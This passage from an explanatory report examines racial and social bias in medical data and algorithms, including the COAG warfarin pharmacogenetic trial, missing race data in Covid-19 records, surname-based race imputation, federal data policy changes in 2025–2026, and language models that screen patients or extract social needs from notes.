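The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of two ways of setting the dose for the first five days. One used clinical information such as age, body size and race, and the other also used the VKORC1 variant and variants 2 and 3 of CYP2C9. They balanced the assignment by race, so each group was 27% Black. After day 5, doses in both groups were adjusted by the same rules. Capsules hid the dose from patients and doctors for four weeks.

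The main outcome was the share of time each patient's INR stayed between 2 and 3, from day 4 or 5 until day 28. The table gives the average for each group. The last column adjusts for center and, where relevant, race.

| Patients | Number analyzed | Genetic formula | Clinical formula | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 |
| Black | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 |
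| Not Black | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 |

Overall, the genetic information made no difference. But Black patients spent 8.3 percentage points less time in the target range when their doctors used it, or about two of the roughly 24 days measured. Their INR was more often too high, and they took longer to reach the target. Other patients did slightly better with the genetic formula, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Weighted by the number of patients in each group, the two differences almost exactly cancel out.

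Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the racial difference could also be due to chance, and its confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 15 points. But they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it would be if they had found the result by searching many subgroups. The trial was too small to show whether the poorer control led to more bleeding.

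Adding correct genetic information made dosing worse, likely because the clinical formula starts Black patients near the average dose Black patients need, and that average already reflects the variants they carry. The genetic formula predicts a higher dose for anyone without the tested variants. Most Black patients have none of those variants, but many of them carry another that the test cannot detect.

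Smaller or less diverse trials would probably have missed this. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed compare COAG with two other large trials, EU-PACT in Europe and the Genetic Informatics Trial (GIFT) in the United States.

| Trial | Participants | Black participants | Result of genetic dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-PACT | 455 | 5 | More time in range than with a fixed dose |
| COAG | 1,015 | 275 | No overall difference from a clinical formula, and worse control for Black patients |
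| GIFT | 1,650 | 106 | More time in range and fewer complications than with a clinical formula |

Race is only one difference between these trials. EU-PACT compared genetic dosing with a fixed dose, which is easier to outperform than a clinical formula, and it gave patients larger doses at the start. GIFT enrolled people aged 65 and over who were having a hip or knee replaced. Its good overall result provides little evidence about Black patients, because they were 6% of participants and were not tested for the African variants.

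By July 2021, trials of genetic warfarin dosing had randomized 10,046 people, 416 of them Black. Two-thirds of the Black participants were in the COAG trial. Asian participants made up 55% of the total, but 88% of them came from trials in China, so the evidence may not apply to people from India or Vietnam either.

### What later formulas changed

Researchers soon tried adding the missing variants. *Ethnicity-specific pharmacogenetics* (2014) describes a formula developed with 349 African American patients and tested on another 129. It explained 27% of the variation in their doses, more than the consortium's formula did.

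Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms that exclude genotypes*, measured how the omissions affected dose predictions for 274 African American patients. The formula on WarfarinDosing.org, a website that doctors use, overestimated the dose by a median of 2.2 mg a day in people who carried a CYP2C9 variant, a large error for someone who needs 4 or 5 mg. A version adjusted for the missing variants predicted doses better.

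The same study shows that the consortium's race term partly makes up for the missing variants on average by lowering every Black patient's predicted dose. But the formula still overestimated the daily dose by 0.7 mg for carriers of a CYP2C9 variant and underestimated it by 0.8 mg for people without the rs12777823 marker. As with the kidney multiplier, a single correction for race was wrong for individual patients in both directions. A test for the variants would distinguish those patients.

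In 2017 Johnson and colleagues revised the guideline to recommend against genetic dosing for Black patients when the only CYP2C9 results are for variants 2 and 3. Doctors should instead use clinical information to set the dose, and should lower it if a fuller test finds one of the other variants. The advice prevents the error seen in COAG, but it leaves many Black patients without genetic dosing until laboratories offer the fuller test. As of 2018, routine tests did not include the other variants, according to Medical Genetics Summaries.

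Using clinical information alone also has risks. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos* found that genetic predictions got worse as patients' African ancestry increased, but the consortium's clinical formula also performed poorly for Latino patients who identified as Black. These patients might get too much warfarin if doctors ignored their genes. The samples were small, so this finding is tentative, but it is a reason for caution.

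More complex models have not removed the problem. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* notes that the lowest average error in the machine-learning literature, 0.77 mg a week, comes from a test on 64 patients. Ordinary linear regression, properly tested on more than 1,000 patients, is off by 10 to 11 mg a week. The paper also cites a review of earlier studies in which few researchers examined why their models made particular predictions, and none broke those explanations down by ancestry. A model could therefore repeat the COAG error even as its average accuracy improved.

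### Genetic scores for other diseases

Warfarin is a fairly simple case, since a few variants have large effects. The risk of heart disease or diabetes depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and researchers combine them in a polygenic score:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

Each g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is a weight estimated in a large genetic study.

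Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers. They have no effect themselves, but people tend to inherit them with a variant that does. The rs12777823 marker seems to be one. It is common in African Americans, Japanese people and Europeans, yet researchers have linked it to warfarin dose only in African Americans. In other populations, people presumably inherit the marker without the variant that affects the dose. A weight estimated in one population can therefore be wrong in another, and a score can contain thousands of such weights.

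Most of the weights in polygenic scores come from data on people of European ancestry. Segun Fatumo and colleagues reported in 2022 that this group made up about 86% of participants in genome-wide studies, while people of African ancestry made up about 1%. Using British data on 17 traits, Alicia Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that polygenic scores were less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry as in people of European ancestry. A clinic that used such scores to decide who gets early screening would be much less reliable at selecting Black patients than White patients.

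African ancestry is a broad category. The VKORC1 variant that lowers the required dose makes up about 15% of the copies of that gene in African Americans, but only 3% to 7% in five groups from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kenya and Gambia. Enrolling more African Americans would therefore improve American formulas for African Americans but would not make them reliable for patients in Nairobi.

### Why enrollment is unequal

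People can join a trial only if one is open near them, they meet its entry rules and somebody invites them. Distrust, a common explanation for low enrollment among Black Americans, is only part of the reason. The Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses gave Black Americans good reason to be wary of medical research, and some patients do refuse because of it.

Acceptance rates help separate these causes. In 2006 David Wendler and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health compared consent rates across 20 health studies that had invited more than 70,000 people. In the three studies that did not test an intervention, about 82% of Black people and 84% of White people agreed to take part. The rates were about 45% for Black people and 42% for White people in studies of clinical interventions, and about 66% and 48% in trials of surgery. In 2021 Joseph Unger and colleagues pooled 35 studies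 of cancer trials. About 58% of Black patients and 55% of White patients accepted when offered a place, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These figures make it hard to blame unequal enrollment mainly on refusal. Distrust could still reduce enrollment in ways the figures miss, because they include only people whom researchers invited. Someone who avoids hospitals because of past mistreatment is never invited. Doctors may also invite the patients they expect to say yes, which would raise the acceptance rate in every group.

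Location probably matters more than refusal. In an earlier review of cancer trials, Unger and colleagues found that more than half of patients had no suitable trial where they were treated. That figure covers patients of all races, but the lack of a local trial is a greater obstacle for people who cannot travel or take unpaid time off. COAG suggests that the choice of sites can help. Its investigators worked in cities including Detroit, Baltimore, Birmingham and New Orleans, which have large Black populations, and more than a quarter of its participants were Black.

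Many trials have eligibility rules that exclude people with diabetes, high blood pressure or poor kidney function, all of which are more common among Black Americans. Some rules also treat a harmless difference as a sign of illness. Cancer trials often require a minimum count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and many healthy people of African ancestry have lower counts because of a gene variant that does not make them more prone to infection. Trials need some of these rules for safety, but each one narrows the group to which the results apply.

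The causes can reinforce one another. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023) describes a simulation of a diagnostic algorithm that learns from the patients whom doctors screen. The simulated Black Americans have less insurance, less access to treatment and a stronger memory of past injustice than the simulated White Americans. The algorithm performs better with samples from more patients, so a group that gets less care also contributes less to its accuracy. The modelers chose these starting conditions, so the simulation can illustrate the process but cannot show which cause is largest.

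If location, eligibility and invitations explain most of the gap, a campaign to persuade Black patients to trust researchers will do little by itself. Sponsors could do more by opening trials at the hospitals where these patients already go, paying for travel and inviting every eligible patient to enroll.

### US rules on trial diversity

In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit diversity action plans for most late-stage drug trials. A company must set enrollment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age and explain how it will meet them, but the law does not require it to reach those goals.

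The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in June 2024. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programs, the agency removed the draft from its website. It restored the page the next month under a court order, then missed a June 2025 deadline for the final version. The legal duty covers only trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the final guidance appears, so until the FDA issues it, the plans are voluntary in practice. Federal equity requirements were still narrowing in late 2026, so a company planning a trial should check whether the FDA has issued the final guidance.

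### Language models that screen patients

Hospitals have begun to use language models to find patients for trials. The model reads a patient's chart, compares it with the trial's eligibility rules and suggests whether staff should consider the patient. Software can read every chart, which staff don't have time to do, so it could reach patients whose doctors would never have mentioned a trial.

Language models that match patients to trials could also add bias of their own. Wang (2024) reported significant inequities in this matching, affecting some racial and gender groups and people with disadvantages such as low income. The paper proposed a method called EquityGuard to detect and reduce these inequities.

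A much larger test of newer models had a more reassuring result. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* covers nine models and 58 trial protocols. For each protocol, the researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions and had physicians check them. They made 34 versions of each, one with no personal identifiers and 33 that added a detail such as race, gender, sexual orientation, unemployment or homelessness. The medical facts stayed the same, so any consistent change in the models' answers came from the added detail.

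The models rated each patient's eligibility from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated differences below 0.10 as trivial. Most identities changed the score by less than 0.05. Only homelessness changed it by more than 0.10, lowering it by 0.12 points. That average could mean that about one homeless patient in eight scored a full point lower than an otherwise identical patient.

The models showed far more bias when the question went beyond the written rules. Describing a patient as homeless lowered the score for likely adherence to the trial by 0.60 points and the score for having the resources to take part by 0.72. The resources score may be partly realistic, since a patient without housing often has trouble getting to appointments. Its effect depends on whether staff respond to a low score by arranging transport or by deciding not to call the patient.

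The descriptions were also complete, unlike many real charts. If a trial requires a recent kidney test and a patient has never had one, even an unbiased model cannot confirm that the patient is eligible.

Language models are therefore likely to narrow the gap where eligible patients aren't being invited and the software applies only the written medical rules. They could widen it if hospitals use them to predict which patients will be reliable participants, or if the models exclude patients for missing test results. Neither study measured enrollment, so a hospital that adopts such a tool should count the patients it flags, those staff invite and those who join, broken down by race and housing status.

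## Race data missing from public health records: the case of Covid-19

A model can predict illness without data on race, but a hospital needs to know each patient's race to check whether the model treats patients equally. US health agencies often lacked this information during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their case records nearly always gave a patient's age and sex, but in the summer of 2020 about half lacked race or ethnicity. The missing data kept health departments from seeing which groups were falling ill, and could make a group with more disease appear to have less.

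### From the test to the health department

*Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* (Spangler, Levy and colleagues, 2022) describes the route of a test result. The patient filled out a form that might not ask about race, and the person taking the sample might not ask either. The sample went to a laboratory, whose database could have different race options from the clinic's. The laboratory sent the result to the state health department, which passed positive cases to the patient's town. Finally, the town or a contractor interviewed the patient to trace contacts, and the interviewer could fill in whatever was still blank.

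The state's data do not show where along this route a patient's race went missing, but the timing suggests possible causes. Race was missing for 21.6% of cases in March 2020 and ethnicity for 32.2%. Both shares fell over the summer, then climbed back to 19.3% and 29.1% in November as cases rose quickly. During that second wave, cases from weeks when their town was having a surge had 26% higher odds of missing race data. Overworked contact tracers or crowded testing sites would each produce this pattern.

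Some patients prefer not to give their race or ethnicity. Spangler and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% were uncomfortable giving this information to health care staff, and other research that found more reluctance among people who had experienced discrimination. Patients are more willing when staff explain that the information helps monitor the quality of care, but staff at drive-through testing sites had little time to explain this.

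Each state or territory decided how to obtain information on race, according to *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Hospitalization and Fatality Rates in the Prevaccination Period*. In New York City, health official Celia Quinn told the Amsterdam News (2023) that the best method was to investigate each case, "which is a huge burden on us". Durham County, North Carolina, managed to keep nearly complete records. Race was missing for at most 4.9% of its cases in any quarter, according to *Local Government Approaches to Combating COVID-19 Inequities*, so the county could see that Hispanic residents were 14% of its population but 32% of its cases.

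### How much was missing, and where

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects case records from the states. Krieger (2020) reported that 51% of about 4.5 million cases lacked data on race or ethnicity when the CDC's demographic tracker first reported data on August 28, 2020. A year later, KPBS (2021) reported that 36% of cases lacked this data, compared with 1% for age or sex. The difference suggests that haste was only part of the problem, because the same clinics and laboratories did report patients' ages.

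Those percentages leave out cases for which the CDC had no individual record, only a total from the state. *Completeness of Race and Ethnicity Reporting in Person-Level COVID-19 Surveillance Data* (2023) includes them and reports that only 39.4% of the 47.9 million cases reported between April 2020 and December 2021 had an individual record with complete race and ethnicity. The CDC therefore lacked complete information for most cases, even though only about a third of the individual records were incomplete.

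The completeness of race data varied by place. In the CDC's records up to late September 2020, race was missing for 0.49% of cases in the District of Columbia and 99.99% in Oklahoma, according to *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*. States also chose what to publish. *Disparities Made Invisible* reports that Nebraska took down its Covid-19 dashboard in the summer of 2021, which left the public without data by race for several months of a nationwide surge.

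Some race data went missing because of how analysts grouped records. US forms have usually asked about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a record can list "Black" for race and have nothing for ethnicity. An analyst who requires both answers discards that record. *Alternative Methods for Grouping Race and Ethnicity to Monitor COVID-19 Outcomes* describes a CDC method that keeps it and counts the person as Black. This method counts a person who is both Black and Hispanic in both groups, so the groups no longer add up to the total.

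### How blank fields can reverse a difference

Analysts often drop incomplete records. This distorts comparisons between groups very little if the blanks fall evenly across them, but it can distort them badly if race is "missing not at random", which here means that the chance of a blank depends on the patient's race. In an invented example, health workers record race for 90% of cases in group A and 50% in group B.

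| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 300 |
| Cases with race recorded | 180 | 150 |
| True rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Rate after dropping blanks | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Group B has 50% more disease than group A, but it appears to have less after the analyst drops the cases with no recorded race. These make up 34% of all cases, close to the real national figure for 2021. If race had been missing from 34% of the cases in each group, the analyst would have counted 132 cases in group A and 198 in group B, and the ratio would still be correct.

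The problem was much more extreme in Texas. PRB, a population research organization, showed that state data from January 2021 included race or ethnicity for 96% of deaths but only 4% of cases. Among patients whose race or ethnicity was recorded, dividing deaths by cases gives a death rate of 53% for Hispanic patients, 50% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. The true rate for all patients was about 1.8%. A death rate of 53% is obviously wrong, but the ratios between groups look plausible, and a developer who looked only at those might conclude that Black patients were half as likely to die as White patients.

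There is evidence that missing race and ethnicity data hid part of the racial gap in reported Covid-19 case rates. In 2021, Katie Labgold and colleagues estimated the missing race and ethnicity in one urban county's case records and corrected for likely errors in the estimates. The gap between Black and White residents was then 1.3 times as large as in the complete records alone, and the gap between Hispanic and White residents was 1.6 times as large.

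In Massachusetts, towns with larger Black populations had no more missing data than other towns, and towns with larger Latino populations had less missing ethnicity data. These town averages don't show whose records were blank within each town, but they are a good reason not to assume that the group with more disease always has more missing data.

### Wrong entries in complete records

Death records rarely lack race data. In Massachusetts, race was missing for only 0.15% of fatal Covid-19 cases. But the race recorded on US death certificates is often wrong for American Indian and Alaska Native people. A funeral director usually completes that part of the certificate, and may ask the family or go by the person's appearance.

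In 2016, Elizabeth Arias and colleagues measured how accurately death certificates record race by comparing them with the race the same people had given in earlier surveys. The certificates recorded race accurately for Black and White people but poorly for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Correcting the errors changed the estimated death rates of American Indian and Alaska Native people from much lower than those of White people to much higher.

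These errors lower a small group's published death rate because the deaths come from death certificates, while the population comes from the census, where people report their own race. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 people in a small group die in a year, and funeral directors record 30% of those who died as White. The group's published rate falls to 700 per 100,000. The White rate barely changes, because the added deaths are few compared with the White population.

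Hospital records have similar errors. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reviews the evidence on EHRs. In surveys at two New York City clinics, 33% and 22% of patients described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's own database. In a large New York City health system, 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity identified. Among those who entered their own, 66.5% chose something different from what the EHR listed. Some of these mismatches may come from a longer list of options rather than a clerk's mistake. In another study of patients who had stayed in two hospitals, the hospitals' records usually matched on race for Black and White patients but often differed for everyone else.

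Errors like these make a biased model look fairer. Suppose a model misses 10% of illness in White patients and 30% in Black patients, and that the two groups are the same size and equally often ill. If the hospital has recorded one in five White patients as Black and one in five Black patients as White, an audit would find miss rates of 14% and 26%. The measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, although the model hasn't changed. Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to state how good their race data are, which would at least warn buyers that an audit may understate the gap.

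### Effects on forecasts, hotspots and funding

Missing race data matters when a model estimates something for each racial group, or when somebody checks the model's errors by group. A forecast of a county's total cases does not use race, so the missing entries cannot change it, though unequal testing can.

*Differential Impact of COVID-19 Risk Factors on Ethnicities in the United States* modeled how risk factors were related to infections and deaths, using states as data points and leaving out those with incomplete data. This left 48 states for White people, 38 for Black people and 33 for Hispanic people. New York was among the states left out because it did not publish cases and deaths by ethnicity. The Hispanic results therefore rest on the fewest states and omit one of the places hit hardest early on.

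Finding hotspots was even harder for small groups. *COVID-19 Among American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* used data from 23 states, which had about half of the known cases among American Indian and Alaska Native people. The case rate in that group was 3.5 times the White rate, but the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 10.1, partly because the ratio in New Mexico was 14.9. Oklahoma has one of the country's largest American Indian populations, yet almost none of its cases in the CDC file for that year included the patient's race. A system that ranked places by cases among American Indian people could not have ranked Oklahoma. The data do not establish that any agency sent tests or vaccines to the wrong place as a result.

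Published concerns about pandemic forecasting are mostly about possible harm. In 2022 Thomas Tsai and colleagues used their experience with a Google and Harvard forecasting model to list the points where unfairness can enter a pandemic forecast, including unequal data. Their list of risks is sensible, but they did not count the people harmed.

The clearest evidence of misallocation comes from the US government's early relief money for hospitals, much of which it distributed according to their past revenue. In 2020 Pragya Kakani and colleagues, including Obermeyer, found that among counties that got the same amount, those with disproportionately large Black populations had more Covid-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. Complete race data would not have fixed the formula, because it used revenue as a stand-in for need, much as the care-management algorithm used spending. Researchers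 could find the problem using census data on race for whole counties, but they could not use such data to identify which patients within a county a model has failed.

### Estimating race from surname and address

When race is missing, researchers can estimate it. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* applied a general method to the CDC's records. The computer fills each blank several times with plausible values, based on the record's other fields, and the analyst combines the results in a way that reflects the uncertainty. This usually assumes that people whose race is missing resemble people whose race is recorded and whose other fields match. In the example with groups A and B, no other field distinguishes the groups, so the method would divide the 170 blanks in the same proportions as the recorded cases. Group A would have about 273 cases and group B 227, so A would still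 appear to have more cases even though B actually has more.

Surnames and addresses add information from outside the record. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. It combines census counts of how people with each surname describe their race with census counts of where each group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

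The symbol ∝ means that the results for all races are scaled to add up to 1. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, someone with that name has an 80% chance of being Black in an area that is home to 8 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 White Americans. The chance is 10% in an area with 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 9 of every 100,000 White Americans. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in a given area.

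The method's accuracy varies by group. In 2016 Kosuke Imai and Kabir Khanna tested an extended version of it on about nine million voters in Florida, who state their race when they register. It identified more than 80% of Black and Latino voters, and wrongly labeled 6% of non-Black voters as Black and 3% of non-Latino voters as Latino. The method works much less well for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people, because their surnames are rarely distinctive. Death certificates also misrecord race most often for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

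The main objection is that the method depends on residential segregation. If Black and White people lived in the same areas in the same proportions, an address would add no information, and the person in the example would have a 50% chance everywhere. Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber also found that the method was most likely to misclassify members of minority groups as White when they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. In a health study, the people it correctly identifies as Black would therefore disproportionately live in segregated and poorer areas. An audit could then attribute to race an effect that comes partly from the neighborhood, and the hospital would learn little about its better-off Black patients.

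Uncertainty in imputed race is a serious problem for decisions about individuals and a smaller one for estimating totals. Labgold and colleagues used imputed race to measure a county's disparity, where the realistic alternative was to drop records with no race listed. Choosing one patient's treatment based on an 80% probability that they belong to a particular race would be much harder to defend. Race can also be inferred from clinical notes, but that has its own risks.

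### US race standards and health data in 2025 and 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories that federal agencies use, and many hospitals follow them too. In 2024, OMB replaced its 1997 standard with one that requires a single question covering both race and ethnicity, a separate "Middle Eastern or North African" category and more detailed answers, according to the Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). Hispanic and Middle Eastern people had often chosen "some other race" under the old standard. Some critics worried that a single question would push Afro-Latino people to choose between two identities.

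The new standard remains in force, but agencies have been slow to use it. OMB has twice postponed the deadline for agencies' plans, from September 2025 to March 2026 (OMB, 2025) and then to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). In May 2026 the Census Bureau reversed its plan to adopt the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly sample of households, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). A think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, opposes the new standard as a more elaborate way of sorting citizens by race. If some hospitals switch and others do not, a developer who pools their records will have to reconcile two sets of categories, as with the two kidney equations.

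By October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries for federal data ended or removed since January 2025, including 38 whole datasets. About 40% of the deletions and changes affected public health surveillance, according to Global Biodefense's *Federal Health Data Takes Biggest Hit* (2026). A White House spokesman told Zapler (*Trump escalates war on federal data*, 2026) that the administration was committed to accurate data and would not spend taxpayers' money on "ideological pet projects".

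The largest proposed change, announced by the Census Bureau (2026) in September 2026, would restrict demographic questions, including race, on the 2030 census. The bureau argues that the count should be "colorblind" apart from questions of residence and allegiance, and that a shorter form could persuade more people to respond. The proposal would not end federal race data. According to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and use existing government records. But the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race without asking people.

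Health researchers need census counts by race to calculate death rates for each group. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. The rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, which can't be seen from the numbers of deaths alone. The American Community Survey could supply some population figures, but it is a sample benchmarked to the census. Estimates of race from surnames and addresses also depend on census answers, so their errors would probably grow as the 2020 counts aged. If the Census Bureau filled in race from older government records, errors in those records could carry over into the new counts.

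None of this is final. People submitted 149,928 comments before the November 2 deadline, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026), and the bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 1, 2027.

### Ethnicity records in the English National Health Service

England has more complete ethnicity records. In 2024 Pineda-Moreno and colleagues examined primary care data on more than 60 million people and found that about one in ten had no recorded ethnicity. Adding hospital records raised completeness to 94%. Most people in England register with one general practice and keep the same National Health Service (NHS) number everywhere, so ethnicity recorded at a hospital can fill a gap in the practice's record. An American who changes insurers may leave partial records in several systems that do not share them.

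Death registrations in England did not record ethnicity when the pandemic began, so the Office for National Statistics linked deaths to the answers people had given in the 2011 census. This avoided having someone else guess a dead person's ethnicity, but it left out people who had arrived since the census. In May 2020, the office reported that Black people were about four times as likely as White people of the same age to die of Covid-19. The CDC's tracker appeared more than three months later, with race data missing for half its cases.

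England's health records included ethnicity for most patients, so the government could use it in a model. In February 2021 it ran patients' records through QCovid, a risk calculator that included ethnicity, and added about 1.7 million people to the list of those it advised to stay at home. Those among them who had not yet been vaccinated also got higher priority for a vaccine.

Ethnicity is missing from fewer health records in England than in the United States, but the entries can still be wrong. In 2021 the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, found that English hospitals overused the category "other" and sometimes recorded different ethnicities for the same patient on different visits. Such errors were more common for minority patients. A developer in England therefore still has to check the entries against what patients say about themselves.

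## Housing, transport and income in the medical record

Health records are also patchy on social determinants of health, such as housing, transport and income. For example, a patient with diabetes who sleeps in his car may have nowhere to keep insulin cold and no reliable way to reach a clinic. A hospital that knew this could offer help. But software could use the same facts to predict that he will miss his next appointment, and the clinic might then give him a worse one.

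### Where a record holds a housing problem

If a patient tells a nurse that he has lost his apartment, the information can be recorded in several places. Hospital staff can add a Z code, a diagnosis code for a circumstance instead of a disease (Z59.02 means unsheltered homelessness). The nurse can fill in a screening form with standard questions about housing, food and transport. A doctor can mention the problem in a free-text note. If nobody writes it down, an analyst can still look up his last address in a neighborhood index, which scores areas on measures such as income and schooling.

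Z codes are the easiest of these for a developer to use, but they are rare. By Medicare's count, about 1.6% of people in traditional Medicare had one on a claim in 2019. Doctors write about social problems much more often than they code them. In a 2022 survey cited in *The Health Record in Depth* (2024), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, 81% of physicians said they recorded social determinants in free text, 61% in checkboxes or similar fields, and 46% in diagnosis codes. These figures count doctors who use each method at all, so the 46% could include doctors who rarely enter a Z code.

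Records also miss needs that patients would report if asked. At the workshop, Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of California, San Francisco, described a comparison in which patients reported far more needs than their charts showed. The university's most complete data came from questions that nurses ask at admission, because California requires them to document every inpatient's housing status.

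Neighborhood indexes cover nearly everyone with an address, but they describe the area, not the person. The National Academies proceedings cite a study of more than 35,000 patients at clinics that serve people with little money or insurance. Almost 30% had at least one social risk, and 42% of those patients lived in neighborhoods that didn't count as disadvantaged. An outreach program that relied on the index would have missed over 4,000 people.

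### Screening and payment rules in 2025 and 2026

Federal rules influence what hospitals record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had asked hospitals to report how many adult inpatients they screened for social needs and how many of those had each need. In 2025 it dropped both measures, starting with the data for 2024, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). Reporting had first become mandatory for 2024, so the requirement never affected a hospital's payment. CMS also removed the measures for psychiatric hospitals, in the Federal Register's *Medicare Program FY 2026 Inpatient Psychiatric Facilities Prospective Payment System Rate Update* (2025).

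Hospitals can still screen patients, but CMS no longer asks them to report the results for these programs. According to a summary by the American Society of Hematology, CMS gave cost as a reason for the change, and some commenters defended the screenings as a source of "critical insights into patient needs".

The other change was to Medicare's payment for hospital stays, which depends on the main diagnosis and on secondary diagnoses that make care more expensive, called complications or comorbidities. CMS gave three homelessness codes this status in October 2023 and seven codes for inadequate or unstable housing in October 2024, so hospitals had a financial reason to enter them. It withdrew the status from all ten on October 1, 2026, as listed in AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from an association of health information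 professionals.

CMS argued that this status should reflect the resources needed to treat a medical condition, and that hospitals should code the illness that got worse instead of the patient's circumstances. *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, reports that many commenters wanted to keep the higher status because homeless patients take more resources to care for. CMS's own analysis partly supported them. The housing codes' effect on costs was close to the level that would justify the higher status, according to *CMS Proposes Removal of Homelessness as a CC*, from the trade publication RACmonitor. If hospitals code only the illness, a man whose infection has cleared may still stay for days because he has nowhere safe to recover, and no medical code will explain those days.

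Hospitals now have less reason to enter the ten codes, so the codes will probably appear less often in records from October 2026 onward, even if the number of homeless patients stays the same. A model trained on data from before and after that date could treat the drop in codes as a fall in homelessness, just as it could treat a laboratory's switch to a different kidney function equation as a change in patients' kidneys.

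### Finding social needs in clinical notes

Because so much of this information is in free text, researchers have tried to extract it with natural language processing (NLP), computer methods for analyzing human language. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, compared language models with Z codes. Their main data were 800 notes on 770 cancer patients who had radiotherapy in Boston. Annotators marked every mention of employment, housing, transport, relationships, social support or having a child under 18. They also marked which mentions were "adverse", meaning the patient might need help.

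Only 3% of the sentences used for training mentioned any of these topics, and 20 of 29,869 concerned housing. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write extra examples, then trained several sizes of Flan-T5, an openly available language model. The best versions scored about 0.7 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed mentions and false alarms. On notes from intensive care units at another Boston hospital, the scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.6.

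Among 48 patients whose notes mentioned at least one adverse social determinant, the best model identified 45 and Z codes identified one.

This shows how little the codes capture, but the study's design explains some of the gap. "Adverse" covered being single, divorced or widowed and having a young child, which hospital staff have little reason to code. Those topics made up about half of the 105 adverse labels in the radiotherapy test notes, while housing and transport made up 10. For part of the dataset, the researchers also chose only patients with social work notes, whose charts were more likely to describe such problems.

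The figure of 45 out of 48 also leaves out false alarms. On the F1 measure, which accounts for them, the model scored 0.71 across patients and the codes scored 0.17, averaged over the types of need. The model still has a large advantage, but neither method can find a need that nobody wrote down.

Guevara and colleagues also tested whether a patient's race or gender changed the labels the models gave. They had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, add these details to invented sentences, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower". The social facts stayed the same, so the labels should not have changed. The table shows how often they did.

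| Task | Trained Flan-T5 models | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Find any mention of a social determinant | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Find an adverse mention | 9.9% | 18.2% |

Hispanic descriptors changed the most labels in the first task and Black descriptors in the second, but the differences between racial groups could be due to chance. One gender difference was statistically significant. In the first task, ChatGPT changed its answer more often when the added gender was female. These percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a group would get too many referrals or too few. GPT-4 could also slightly reword the rest of a sentence, and that alone might change a label.

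The trained models were steadier, but their training and test data came from patients who were 86% White. Only 8 of the 154 patients in the test set were Black, too few to show whether the models perform equally well on real notes about Black patients.

Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers are now comparing the resources they require with those of simpler methods. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) develops both rule-based and language-model methods for the task. A rule might search for phrases such as "lives in a shelter". Rules need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but a language model can recognize wording that nobody thought to list. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues,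 2025) applies language models to records in France, where the phrasing and the social safety net differ from those in Boston.

### Missed appointments and double-booking

Clinics lose time when patients miss visits, so many book two people into the same slot. Newer scheduling software chooses whom to double-book. It predicts each patient's chance of missing the visit from features such as past attendance, zip code and employment status, then arranges the day to keep costs down.

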